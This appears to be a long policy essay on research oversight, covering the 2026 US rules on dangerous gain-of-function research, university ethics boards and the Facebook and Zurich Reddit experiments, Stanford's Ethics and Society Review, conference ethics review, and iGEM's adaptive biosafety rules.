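Once the work has started, the virologist's duties depend on how serious the change is. If a project that was never sent to the national body begins to look like potential dangerous research, she should halt it, analyse the risk with the review entity and inform the agency. The 24-hour reporting deadline applies only if the work may have become the prohibited kind.

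Agencies can bar an offender from federal life-science funds, revoke her current grants, and attribute the violation to her employer. Grant terms will also make compliance "material" to the government's decision to pay, a term from the False Claims Act, which the government uses against people who obtain federal money by false statements. A knowingly false attestation could therefore lead to a fraud case.

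### What a random audit can find

Most researchers will attest that the definition does not apply to them, so the review system depends heavily on how many mistaken attestations the national body can find through its random audit.

Suppose there are 200 negative attestations in a year and two of them are wrong. An audit at the maximum rate of 25% samples 50 and leaves 150. The chance that the first wrong form is among the 150 is 150/200. If it is, the chance that the second is there too is 149/199. The chance of sampling at least one of them is therefore:

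1 − (150/200 × 149/199) ≈ 0.44

More often than not, the auditors never see either form. They see both only about 6% of the time.

Auditors can also miss a mistake on a form they sample, because they have to recognise it from what the researcher wrote, and a researcher who overlooked a danger will not have described it. If auditors spot a wrong attestation half the time they read one, the chance of catching at least one of the two falls to about 23%.

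A random audit is much better at revealing widespread error than at catching a single overlooked experiment, which matters most if one virus can start a pandemic. If ten of the 200 forms were wrong, a sample of 50 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. The audit could therefore show that researchers in general misunderstand the definition, and the government could improve its guidance. Auditors would be more likely to catch a single dangerous experiment if they concentrated on the laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents, but the policy mentions only random selection.

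### Evans's case against lists

Evans argues that what a piece of knowledge makes possible depends on who has it. A published method is of little use to someone without the training, the equipment and the unwritten tricks that scientists learn by working together, while a harmless-looking result may be dangerous to publish if many people already have everything else they need. Rules built around lists do not account for this, he says, because they treat dangerous knowledge as separate, recognisable pieces that a government can release or withhold.

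His evidence against the list-based policy is that it missed research that had helped to prompt the idea of dual-use research of concern, such as a 1997 Penn State project on aerosols that get past the lungs' natural defences and the construction of poliovirus from scratch in 2001. It also missed gene drives, which are genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, unless the work involved a listed agent. The 2026 policy applies to any biological agent, so it should cover these cases better.

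| Research | 2014 policy | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Making H5N1 spread between mammals | Covered | Covered, with no federal funding if it could seriously harm society |
| Aerosols of unlisted agents that get past the lungs' defences | Not covered | Covered if they make an agent easier to spread and could seriously harm society |
| Building poliovirus from scratch | Not covered | Doubtful, because the clause on recreating agents applies to eradicated or extinct ones |
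| Gene drives in wild insects | Not covered | Unclear, because the definition of an agent centres on microbes and infectious material |

The improvement is real but incomplete, partly because the seven outcomes are themselves a list.

Evans (2022) also disputes that scientists can tell when their own work is open to misuse. *When All Research Is Dual Use* describes researchers at an American drug company who used AI to predict whether molecules were toxic. They had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, but wrote that they were "not trained to consider" misuse, and did so only when the organisers of a security conference invited them to speak about it. They then set their models to favour toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In under six hours they had 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal, including the nerve agent VX.

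The survey *Unmet Expectations* suggests that this is normal. Of the life scientists who took part, 70% had received training about laboratory accidents, but only 13% about deliberate misuse and 7% about the release of dangerous information. The survey seems to have been small, since one of its branches had only 17 respondents.

The 2026 policy may have made this problem worse. Under the old rules, a scientist could look up her virus on a list. Now she has to predict what an experiment will do and how it might affect society, so more depends on a skill that few scientists have learned. The policy requires institutions to train researchers every year, and much will depend on whether the training teaches them to think about misuse or only to fill in the form.

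Evans would treat all research as potentially dual-use and have scientists, funders and security specialists discuss the risks throughout a project. Officials would test different forms of governance as experiments. He mentions a Federal Bureau of Investigation unit that builds long-term relationships with laboratories, so that scientists have someone to ask, and military research programmes whose managers consult ethical and legal advisers while designing them. These arrangements could identify dangers that no list includes, but they don't establish who stops a project if the participants disagree. A funding officer with hundreds of applications also needs a way to choose which ones to discuss. Evans concedes that lists will remain essential for known threats.

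### Computer models and private money

The policy would still not cover the drug company's experiment. VX is a chemical, and the policy does not prohibit purely computational work, even when it produces designs for new biological agents, unless a country or institution of concern takes part. The policy applies once a proposal includes plans to make the agent.

There are good reasons to draw the line there, since a design on a computer cannot infect anyone and a rule for all biological software would cover a great deal of harmless work. But a file is easy to copy, and the person who eventually makes the agent may have no federal grant. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work that combines biology and AI.

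The supplier of synthetic DNA may then be the next one able to notice a dangerous design. NIH issued guidance on a new national screening policy on 13 November 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a page that tracks regulatory changes. The requirement again applies to researchers with federal funding, who by 13 July 2027 must buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that follow the policy.

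Private funding remains the largest gap. A university that receives federal life-science money must look for dangerous gain-of-function research funded by other sources and report it once a year to its main federal funder. However, the prohibition applies only to federal funding, and the government merely encourages the university to stop the work. During an earlier revision, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2023) argued that the government should extend binding regulation to private institutions. The Center said voluntary compliance might be enough for recombinant DNA, but the potential harm from this research is much greater. The 2026 policy leaves the matter to a working group.

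### An experiment that becomes risky midway

Rules based on proposals can also miss risks that appear only once the work is under way. David Gillum, a biosafety specialist who led the 2024 survey of practitioners, imagines a routine experiment in which a scientist removes a gene from *E. coli* to find out what it does. To confirm the result, she returns the gene to the bacteria on a plasmid, a small ring of DNA. Sometimes the bacteria then grow far too many of the hair-like filaments on their surface, a change that can accompany greater virulence. Nothing in the proposal would have worried a reviewer, and a junior scientist who sees the "shaggy" bacteria may not realise that the change matters.

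The danger may increase again after publication. Another laboratory could put the same gene into *Shigella* or *Salmonella*, disease-causing relatives of *E. coli*. Gillum (2025), in *Better Biosecurity for the Bioeconomy*, therefore wants checks on research before it starts, while it is under way, and before the results are released. He points out that aviation, nuclear power and drug development have checks at several stages.

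He criticised both Executive Order 14292 and the Risky Research Review Act, a bill introduced in March 2025, for concentrating on the start of a project. The bill would create a central board to review high-risk research before it begins, and only one of its nine members would have a background in biosafety.

The July 2026 policy, which came out after Gillum's article, partly addresses the criticism. It requires researchers to keep evaluating their work and to halt it if the risk changes. But the university's review entity has to make yearly checks only on projects that the national body has reviewed. In the *E. coli* project, the policy relies on the scientist to notice the change, although a biosafety officer might hear of it during an inspection. She would then have to decide whether filaments on a laboratory strain could have significant consequences for society, and she might reasonably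 conclude that they could not.

Scientists can lose their funding for failing to recognise dangerous research as well as for failing to report it. This penalty gives them a strong reason to watch for unexpected results, but it could also discourage a junior researcher from mentioning an odd-looking culture, particularly if the head of the laboratory would then have to stop the project. Gillum wants the person who checks the work to act more as a partner of the research team than as a policeman.

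His larger proposal is a National Biosafety and Biosecurity Agency. NIH, the CDC, the Department of Agriculture and others now each apply their own rules, and institutions have to guess who decides what a term such as "highly transmissible" means. The agency would set common definitions, apply the same standards to universities, government and industry, train and certify biosafety staff, and run an anonymous system for reporting incidents.

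A single agency could close the gap for private laboratories if Congress gave it the power. It is less clear whether it could supply the checks during research that Gillum considers essential, because those need people who visit laboratories and understand the experiments, and many institutions have only one or two biosafety practitioners. Gillum gives no estimate of the cost. He also wants the agency to help researchers rather than act as an enforcer, which would encourage them to be open but leaves unclear who would deal with a laboratory that refuses to cooperate. The comparison with drug development is also limited, because a drug trial follows a planned sequence towards one product, while a basic research project may change direction every few weeks.

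### Vague terms and chilled research

Microbiologists objected to the 2026 policy within days. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) called the definitions broad and the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. It warned that banning whole areas of research would leave the country less able to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should invest in facilities and training instead of risking a ban on research that helps detect, prevent and treat illness.

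The society represents people whose grants are at stake, but supporters of stricter rules also find the wording vague. Lipsitch said the policy could be anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", depending on how officials apply it (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins, told Reardon she thought the policy was meant to discourage all kinds of infectious disease research.

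Some evidence of such a chill comes from the period of the executive order. Gillum writes, without giving numbers, that some researchers gave up promising work or took it abroad, and that others rewrote their proposals in vague language to avoid review. The rewriting is especially worrying because it makes reviewers less likely to notice a real danger.

The policy partly addresses these objections. It does not prohibit the development of essential medical products or of countermeasures against biological weapons, and reviewers are to weigh the benefits of such work against the possible harm. Some vagueness may be unavoidable, because the 2014 policy listed specific agents and therefore missed others. Agencies could remove much of the uncertainty by publishing worked examples, including experiments on either side of the line between a substantial and a non-trivial risk.

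The argument about wording stems from a disagreement about where the danger lies. Gronvall told Undark that policymakers were worrying about research far less dangerous than the viruses evolving in "nature's gigantic lab" (*The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, 2024). Other experts distrust the existing system. Some of them cite the debate over the origin of COVID-19, in which they think leading scientists dismissed a laboratory leak too quickly.

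Gronvall's comparison is a good reason to protect research on natural viruses, but it does not justify any particular experiment, because the natural threat exists with or without it. Whether an experiment is worth its risk depends on how much it would improve vaccines, treatments or surveillance, and on whether a safer one could provide the same knowledge.

### Deadlines in November and January

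Press reports and official notices give different dates for the policy because it contains more than one deadline. CIDRAP reported that it would be implemented in mid-November 2026. Funding agencies had 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to research institutions, and NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) mentions only this deadline. The policy also gives departments 180 days, until 16 January 2027, to issue guidance suited to their missions and powers. The national review body was due by 18 October.

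Institutions have the same 180 days to set up a review entity, appoint the responsible official and establish procedures. If an agency used all of its 120 days, a university would have 60 left to act on the guidance. UCLA (2026) told its researchers at the end of July that they did not need to act immediately but should watch for work that might fall under the seven outcomes.

In mid-November the policy was still on Harvard Medical School's watchlist of future changes, with no implementation guidance from NIH. The page's latest entry is dated 16 November, a day before the 120-day deadline, so it doesn't show whether NIH missed the deadline. Meanwhile, projects that NIH flagged as potentially dangerous remain paused.

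Biosafety specialists have started working out the details themselves. In September, Gillum and Rebecca Moritz asked researchers, biosafety staff and research administrators to comment on a preliminary white paper on what the guidance should look like, according to the Pandora Report (2026). The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years and take account of new technology and any difficulties in applying the policy.

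## Ethics boards and the research they do not cover

Ethics boards, the local bodies that review research on human participants, work under a federal regulation that discourages them from considering what others might do with a published result. Dual-use reviewers have to consider this.

The regulation, usually called the Common Rule, is based on the principles of the 1979 Belmont Report. That report followed abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which US government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. The Common Rule therefore focuses on the people researchers study. It applies to research that a federal department conducts or funds.

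### What an ethics board weighs

A board has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. A psychologist who wants to test how sleep loss affects memory sends the board her protocol, consent form and data storage plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) exempts some low-risk studies, allows an experienced member to approve certain others that carry minimal risk, and requires the full board to review the rest. The board must determine that the risks to volunteers are as small as the design allows and reasonable in relation to the benefits, that the selection is fair, and that volunteers will give informed consent unless the rules permit a waiver. It can require changes, refuse approval or suspend a study that has already started.

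US regulation 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), which East Carolina University's *Criteria for IRB Approval* reproduces, covers how ethics boards weigh a study's risks against its benefits. Boards should leave out "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy, but they count the importance of the expected knowledge as a benefit. They can therefore consider a study's future usefulness but not future harm from its findings.

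Without the restriction, a board could block a study of policing or immigration because its members disliked the policies the findings might support.

Much AI research gets no review of its wider effects. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) describes a Stanford project to build an AI tool for diagnosing certain cancers, which reviewers worried insurance companies might use to deny claims. An ethics board could check how such a team recruits patients and protects their records, but the insurers' use of the tool would be outside its remit. If the team used only existing data without names, the board might never see the project. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, note that many boards decline to review AI work because its subject is an algorithm and not a person.

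Boards can also overlook harms that do fall within their remit. *Navigating the Ethics of Internet Measurement* (2025), based on interviews with researchers who study how the internet works, describes a board that focused on the usual methods of psychology and did not consider the danger to people living under repressive governments.

### Two experiments on social media users

For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people. Some saw fewer posts containing positive words, and others saw fewer containing negative words. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in June 2014 as *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote slightly more negatively, by about one word in a thousand. No one had asked the users to take part, and the paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's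 general data policy as consent.

Adam Kramer worked at Facebook and Jeffrey Hancock at Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board did not review the experiment because it concluded that Hancock was not directly engaged in human research. Its reasons were that Facebook had run the experiment and that he had seen only the results, without any individual's data. As a private company using its own money, Facebook did not have to follow the Common Rule. The journal later published an expression of concern, in which its editor accepted both points but worried that Facebook's practices had not been fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

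If Hancock had altered the feeds himself, he would have needed the board's approval, and he might well have got it. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer argued at the time that a board could reasonably have waived consent for a study with so little risk. The weakness is that the need for review depended on who ran the experiment rather than on what happened to the users.

The University of Zurich's AI persuasion experiment went to an ethics committee. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers there used AI to post on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The AI accounts made more than a thousand comments and posed as, among others, a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

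The committee had told the team beforehand that the study would be "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not tell the users, and they broke the forum's rules, which prohibit undisclosed AI comments. According to the forum's moderators, the team also switched during the experiment to arguments tailored to each user's apparent age, sex and politics, without returning to the committee. The university said that the committee's assessments are recommendations without legal force and that researchers are responsible for their own projects.

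The moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025 and filed a complaint. The university stood by its approval but said the principal investigator had received a warning, as Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit banned the accounts, and the researchers decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

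Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, told Horizons in *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that study participants are providing a service and must be told about the risks, even low ones. Her point concerns participants, the people ethics review exists to protect. Cornell's board had no jurisdiction over Facebook, and Zurich's committee could not enforce its sensible advice. Neither case depended on the clause about long-range effects.

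### One protocol, 43 boards

Even boards with full authority disagree about the same study. Green, Lowery and colleagues (2006) sent one observational study to the boards responsible for 43 clinics of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (*Impact of institutional review board practice variation on observational health services research*). They had designed it to qualify for expedited review, the quick route for minimal-risk work. The board used that route at 10 sites, insisted on a full review at 31, exempted the study at one, and rejected it as too dangerous at one. The applications took about 4,680 hours of staff time over 19 months. Twelve sites asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two insisted on them.

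McWilliams and colleagues (2003) found a similar spread when 31 boards assessed a genetic study of cystic fibrosis. The boards rated its risk from minimal to high. Seven gave it an expedited review, and 24 sent it to the full board.

Local knowledge may justify some variation between boards, but it can hardly explain why one board considers a study exempt and another thinks it too risky to permit. Since January 2020 the Common Rule has required most federally funded studies involving more than one US institution to use a single board. This spares researchers from contradictory rulings, but it does not improve the chosen board's judgement, and a mistake now applies at every site.

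Reviewers at academic conferences are no more consistent. A participant in *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (2026), a study of ethics committees at computer security conferences, had seen one leading conference reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it.

### Stanford's condition on funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review tries to cover the long-range effects that ethics boards leave out. In Stanford University's *Q&A*, the computer scientist Michael Bernstein traces the idea to an email about a rejected grant application, in which the philosopher Debra Satz remarked that ethics boards look at risks to human subjects rather than to human society. In 2020, they and several colleagues arranged for Stanford HAI, which funds AI projects across the university, to withhold grant money until applicants had gone through a review of their projects' risks to society.

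Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, the instructions for applicants, separates the two jobs as follows:

| Concern | Ethics board | Ethics and Society Review |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | People in the study | People on whom companies or governments later use the technology |
| Money | Payment of participants | Effects on wages and jobs |
| Vulnerable groups | Effects during the study | Effects after deployment |

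An applicant adds about a page to her proposal. For each risk, she describes what could go wrong, states a principle that researchers in her field should follow, and commits to a design that applies it. If she is developing a sensor that detects stress at work, one risk is that an employer might use it to spy on staff. She could state the principle that the people being measured should control the data, and commit to running the software only on the wearer's own device.

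Stanford HAI first judges the proposals on scientific merit and sends only those it would like to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panellists read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. In the pilot, panellists came from nine departments, including anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. They write comments for the applicants and score their own level of concern from 1 to 5, but applicants don't see the scores. The panel then meets to discuss the most worrying projects. It clears some straight away and asks the other applicants to respond. The panel's chairs handle the correspondence so that panellists can criticise colleagues anonymously. The exchange takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.

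The panel can delay funding but cannot refuse it. If the two sides fail to agree, Stanford HAI's leadership decides, and it has already said it would like to fund the project.

A proposal for AI tutoring systems went through several of these steps. The panel asked whether schools might use the systems to replace teachers, and whether software rewarded for keeping pupils enrolled would neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers promised to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups, and work with experts in educational equity. A team working on stress sensors promised only to explain the privacy features of its design in every paper, which would not stop a company from copying the sensor without them.

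### Evidence from the pilot

In its first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. It sent back all six large proposals and ten of the seed proposals, together 39% of the total, and three of the seed teams had to respond more than once. The panel eventually supported all 41, although at least one panellist wanted to veto several.

For 26 of the 35 seed proposals, panellists raised risks that the applicants had not mentioned. This is fairly good evidence that outsiders notice risks that researchers miss, though Bernstein and colleagues did not assess how serious the new risks were.

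They also surveyed the seed-grant researchers and received 26 answers, covering 23 projects. All 26 respondents were willing to go through the review again, about eight only if they had to. Fifteen (58%) agreed at least somewhat that the review had influenced their project's design. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 37% to 77%. Of the six respondents whose proposals the panel had sent back, four (67%) agreed at least somewhat.

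The interviews support a more cautious conclusion. Of 16 researchers, four could name a concrete change they had made, and one of these had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five reported no change. The remaining researcher thought the panel's comments could have made a difference, but they concerned data the team had already collected.

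Bernstein and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure attitudes beforehand, and a few researchers had applied to the programme because of the review. More importantly, the study measured opinions and intentions within months of the review, so it cannot show whether the teams kept their promises or whether anyone outside Stanford was better off. The founders planned to ask for yearly updates. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* requires recipients to submit a final report on findings, impact, future plans and publications, but does not list the promised safeguards among the report's topics.

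### The NeurIPS impact statement

In the same year that Stanford began its review, NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, tried to get researchers to think about harm at the end of a project by requiring papers to include a statement on the work's broader impact, "including possible societal consequences—both positive and negative" (quoted in *Don't "research fast and break things"*, 2022). Ethics experts examined papers that the technical reviewers had flagged.

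In 2021, NeurIPS dropped the compulsory section and moved its subject into a checklist. It also adopted ethics guidelines, and that year it accepted several papers conditionally and rejected one on ethical grounds. Authors now have to state in the checklist whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. *ARA* (2026), a paper on automated checks of whether research is reproducible, answers yes and justifies this in two sentences.

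A checklist takes less effort than an essay and probably produces less empty prose, but it is also easier to complete without thinking. Neither can change the research much, because researchers fill it in after they have collected their data and built their system.

The best evidence on late review comes from another AI conference, ICLR, which publishes its reviews even for rejected papers. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) found 2,498 submissions that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. They traced 446 that authors had resubmitted or published elsewhere after a rejection or withdrawal, and compared the versions. In 217 cases nothing relevant had changed, and in 153 the authors had mainly changed their wording. Only 76 papers, or 17%, had new methods or procedures that addressed the concern, such as removing names from data or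 adding a safety evaluation. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped them after rejection.

The 17% does not measure how much research the flags improved. Some of those authors might have made the changes anyway, others may have abandoned a project because of a flag and so gone uncounted, and a flag can be mistaken. The closest Stanford equivalent to the 17% is the four of 16 interviewees who could name a concrete change, rather than the higher 58% figure, and even that comparison is rough because most of their projects had raised little concern.

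Nishi and colleagues recommend that conferences review ethics before the main experiments, as Stanford does, and that authors who resubmit a paper disclose in confidence any ethical concerns that earlier reviewers raised. The second proposal would take little effort and would remove the incentive to try another conference in the hope of less attentive reviewers.

### The burden on harmless research

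Many researchers think there is already too much ethics review. The 4,680 hours in the veterans' study went into a project that only observed ordinary care, and most of the revisions boards demanded were to the wording of consent forms. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, write that some researchers now treat approval as a "tick box" exercise. Reviewing research for its effects on society could be worse, because almost any research could harm someone eventually, and a cautious panel could always ask for another safeguard.

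The Stanford founders reply that their process is light: it requires a one-page statement, applies only to projects that are about to receive money, and aims to reduce risks rather than eliminate them. None of the interviewees wanted a shorter statement, and many asked for more guidance. The founders also estimated that having staff read the proposals first could cut the number the faculty panel reviews by about half.

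This reply is convincing for a small programme whose panel can use its own judgement. It would be less convincing for a university that reviewed thousands of projects, because its panel would need the standard forms and fixed criteria that made the older boards slow. One engineer in the pilot already found the later rounds "a little bit like busy work" and could not see how they differed from an ordinary ethics review.

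The burden of review is also badly distributed. Facebook's experiment on nearly 700,000 people did not go through university review, while a harmless study in veterans' clinics went through dozens of reviews. Exempting more low-risk work would give boards time for projects that no board now reviews.

Some engineers worried that a panel with the power to reject proposals would start to score projects on their social value or keep researchers away from important but uncomfortable questions. The founders answer that researchers can look for money elsewhere. That option protects academic freedom only as long as few funders adopt the model, and it also lets a researcher with a dangerous project avoid the panel. However, 20 of the 26 people surveyed agreed at least somewhat that the panel should be able to reject proposals.

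### Adoption by 2026

The review has continued at Stanford. By November 2024 it had covered more than 160 proposals, involving over 250 researchers and $67 million. Panellists or applicants had identified bias as a risk in 80% of the projects and deliberate misuse in 61%. One project involved software that predicts whether new chemicals are toxic. The examples in the instructions made the applicants realise that someone could use it to design poisons, the same danger that had surprised the drug company's researchers. The panel considered their first safeguards too weak. The team then consulted policymakers, companies and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate and returned to the panel for help. In response, the panel developed a framework on the misuse of AI in biomedicine.

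Applicants to the 2026 call, which closed in August, still had to submit a statement, and the panel's recommendations were among the criteria for choosing about 25 projects. The grants are useful, but at most $75,000 each, they are too small to give the panel much influence over a well-funded laboratory.

Other institutions mostly offer advice rather than impose conditions. Northeastern University and the universities of Pittsburgh and Utah give researchers pools of experts to consult, according to *Conference Submission and Review Policies to Foster Responsible Computing Research* (2024). The researchers who seek such advice are probably not the ones who most need it. The European Union has long gone further, showing that a funder can require ethics review on a large scale. Under its Horizon 2020 research programme, every applicant filled in an ethics checklist and every proposal in line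 for funding went through an ethics review, as *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes.

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 directs the National Science Foundation (NSF), which pays for much of the basic research at American universities, to consider ethical, social, safety and security issues when it assesses proposals. Applicants would have to describe any foreseeable risks to society or declare that there are none, according to PolicyRisk's *§19052 Research Ethics*. The law set a deadline of August 2024, and NSF published its request for comments later that month, after the deadline.

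The responses differed on who should assess ethics. FASEB, a federation of biology societies, noted in its *Washington Update* that NSF chooses reviewers for their scientific knowledge, and asked for a separate ethics process. Stanford HAI recommended adding one or two suitable reviewers to the existing panels because a separate process would take longer to set up. That would cost less than Stanford's own system, but an extra reviewer who submits a score does not ask applicants to change their designs.

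## A student competition that revises its own safety rules

The International Genetically Engineered Machine competition (iGEM) reviews its safety rules every year, whereas US officials have to review the policy on high-risk research only every four years. iGEM is a contest in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things to perform new functions, and most of its competitors are students.

iGEM began in 2003 as a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students designed DNA to make cells blink, as *400 synthetic biology projects promote sustainable development* recounts. Five teams competed in 2004 and 397 in 2023, when more than 8,000 people took part, according to Bao, in *Engaging Scientists in Biorisk Management*. A team usually plans its project in the spring, works in the laboratory over the summer and presents its results in the autumn at the Grand Jamboree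 in Paris. More than 400 teams took part in 2025, according to the Public Health Agency of Canada's *The International Genetically Engineered Machines (iGEM)* (2026).

### What a team must declare

Each team describes its project, the risks and its precautions on a safety form. iGEM's *Safety Forms* (2021) required a first version in late June and a final version, signed by the team's lead scientist, by 1 October. iGEM encourages students, rather than their instructors, to fill in the form.

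iGEM sorts activities into three grades and publishes the rules for them afresh each year:

| Grade | Examples |
|---|---|
| Prohibited | Releasing engineered organisms, using dangerous pathogens, experimenting on people |
| Closely checked | Work with animals, parts from exotic organisms, some work on antimicrobial resistance |
| Ordinary checks | Standard organisms and parts on a "White List" of those known to be safe |

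Teams must submit a separate "check-in" form and get permission before using an organism or part that is not on the White List. Students may not test their product even on themselves, and they need permission to use human samples such as swabs or blood (iGEM, 2021).

Two companies do the routine screening, according to *The synthetic-biology challenges for biosecurity*. One uses software to find hazardous engineered parts. The other employs certified biosafety professionals, who read each team's account of its project and look for dangers the students have missed, once when most teams are about to start laboratory work and again when most have finished. Difficult cases go to iGEM's safety and security committee, whose members are volunteers, including specialists and current and former regulators from several countries.

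iGEM can disqualify a team that breaks the rules and report it to its university. Unapproved work with animals is one of the most common reasons for disqualification, according to iGEM's blog. The organisers also use rewards. Safety work counts towards a team's medal, and there is a special prize for it.

The committee's approval only allows a team to take part in the competition. iGEM (2018) told participants that it could not certify a project as completely safe or as legal where they worked. iGEM relies on each team's university to supervise the laboratory, which is reasonable as long as the university knows what the students are doing.

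### One season's cases, the next season's rules

Each year iGEM's organisers state how they expect a proposed rule change to affect teams and improve oversight. After the season, they review the cases that tested the system or that it missed, and adjust the rules. *Experimentation in Biosecurity Governance* (Evans, Beal and colleagues, 2020) gives DNA screening as an example. iGEM used to compare the sequences in each project with those of known pathogens. The reviews showed that this flagged harmless parts and missed projects that could do harm without involving a known pathogen, so iGEM began to screen parts for what they do. The paper gives no error rates from before or after, so it is hard to know how much the change helped.

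A 2018 case shows the problem with judging a gene by the species it came from. A European team wanted to use a group of genes that helps *Salmonella* cause disease. The students first named a type of *Salmonella* on the list of the Australia Group, a set of countries that coordinate their export controls. They then realized they needed a closely related type that was not on the list, although the genes do the same thing in both. Canadian biosafety officials could not say whether the controls would apply to a shipment from Canada, and the team avoided the question by finding a supplier inside the European Union.

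Screeners also cannot solve the problem by flagging everything that closely resembles a listed gene. Smallpox has a gene whose protein strongly suppresses the human immune system. The matching protein in cowpox differs in only 11 of its 263 building blocks, but is far less effective.

Screening by function is also difficult, because someone has to decide which functions are dangerous and how reliable a prediction must be before it justifies a restriction. It can miss harms that nobody associates with biology. In 2018 a team from Bielefeld in Germany planned to engineer bacteria that would extract copper from electronic waste. The students realised that someone could use such bacteria to destroy working electronics, and they switched to capturing metal from mine water. They noticed the danger because earlier teams at their university had worked on misuse.

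### The gene drive of 2016

A gene drive spreads because parents pass it to more than the usual half of their offspring. In 2016, students at the University of Minnesota tried to build one in yeast. It would remove a gene, turning the yeast red, and a second "recovery" drive would put the gene back. They got some components to work but never made a functioning drive.

iGEM learned what the team was doing only when the students arrived at the final event to present it. Millett, Alexanian and colleagues (2022), in *iGEM and Gene Drives*, explain how every check had failed. The team had completed its safety form, but the professional who read it did not flag the project, and many such professionals had probably not heard of gene drives in June 2016. The university's biosafety office had no reporting requirement for gene drives, and nobody had told it about this one. iGEM's own screening was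 designed to find pathogens, export-controlled items and exotic or invasive species, and the project involved none of them.

The committee had discussed gene drives in September 2015 but thought it had several years to write a policy. The students presented their project less than 11 months after the publication of a key experiment in yeast.

They had not tried to hide anything, and leading gene drive researchers told the press that the project was not dangerous. iGEM still treated it as a near miss. The committee drafted a policy during the event, asked leading researchers to review it and published it in February 2017. iGEM now forbids gene drives unless a team persuades the committee to make an exception. The students and their faculty adviser must hold a conference call with experts, including at least one scientist who has worked on gene drives and one current or former regulator. iGEM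 can disqualify a team that fails to declare a gene drive.

Three teams declared gene drives in 2017 and three more in 2018, but the committee found that none was building one. Some were inserting a DNA-cutting enzyme at random places in the genome, and others were working with cells that could not pass the change to offspring. iGEM rewrote its definition in November 2018 to exclude both kinds of work. No team declared a gene drive between then and early 2022, when Millett and his co-authors published their account. While writing it, they noticed that readers could mistake the examples in the new definition for a complete list, and iGEM changed the wording again.

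The second revision is a better example of adaptive oversight than the first. In 2016 the committee was reacting to a surprise, although its earlier discussions helped it react quickly. By 2018 it had two seasons of evidence that part of the rule had caused six false alarms, and it changed that part.

The lack of declarations since then is harder to interpret. The clearer definition may have ended the false alarms, but teams may also have avoided gene drives because of the extra paperwork, or failed to declare them. Millett and colleagues, two of whom work for iGEM, suggest that the policy may be putting teams off. Much of the published evidence on iGEM's safety programme comes from its staff and their regular co-authors.

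iGEM later began requiring permission for all work with spore-forming fungi, including baker's yeast. The rule does not concern gene drives, but it would have brought the Minnesota project to the committee's attention.

### Treating rules as hypotheses

Evans and his 17 co-authors, who include David Gillum and Rebecca Moritz, want other overseers to work in a similar way. They argue that governments and institutions keep trying new forms of biosecurity oversight but rarely evaluate or compare them, and they propose treating each new rule as an experiment.

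The people introducing a rule would first write down their assumptions about how science works, who has authority over it and where the danger lies. Export controls, for example, are based on the assumption that the threat is abroad. Writing this down might help an official notice that the controls do nothing about a malicious employee in a domestic laboratory. The rule-makers would then state what they expect the rule to achieve, decide how to measure it, and share the results, including failures and near misses, with others who have tried something similar.

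For instance, a university might expect its biosafety officer to hear about more unexpected results if she met each research team halfway through a project. To test this, it could introduce the meetings in half its departments and count the reports of unexpected results from both halves for a year. If the numbers were the same, it could drop or change the meetings.

Evans and colleagues caution that security rules are designed not to fail catastrophically, so nobody can deliberately test them until they do. Many different people design and apply the rules, and no experimenter controls the conditions. Evans and colleagues therefore compare their idea to the cycle in which engineers design, build and test a product, rather than to a controlled trial. Publishing the details of a case that reviewers missed could also help someone who wants to cause harm, and institutions have reputations and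 commercial secrets to protect. Evans and colleagues think discussing how a review process works is less risky than discussing particular dangerous cases.

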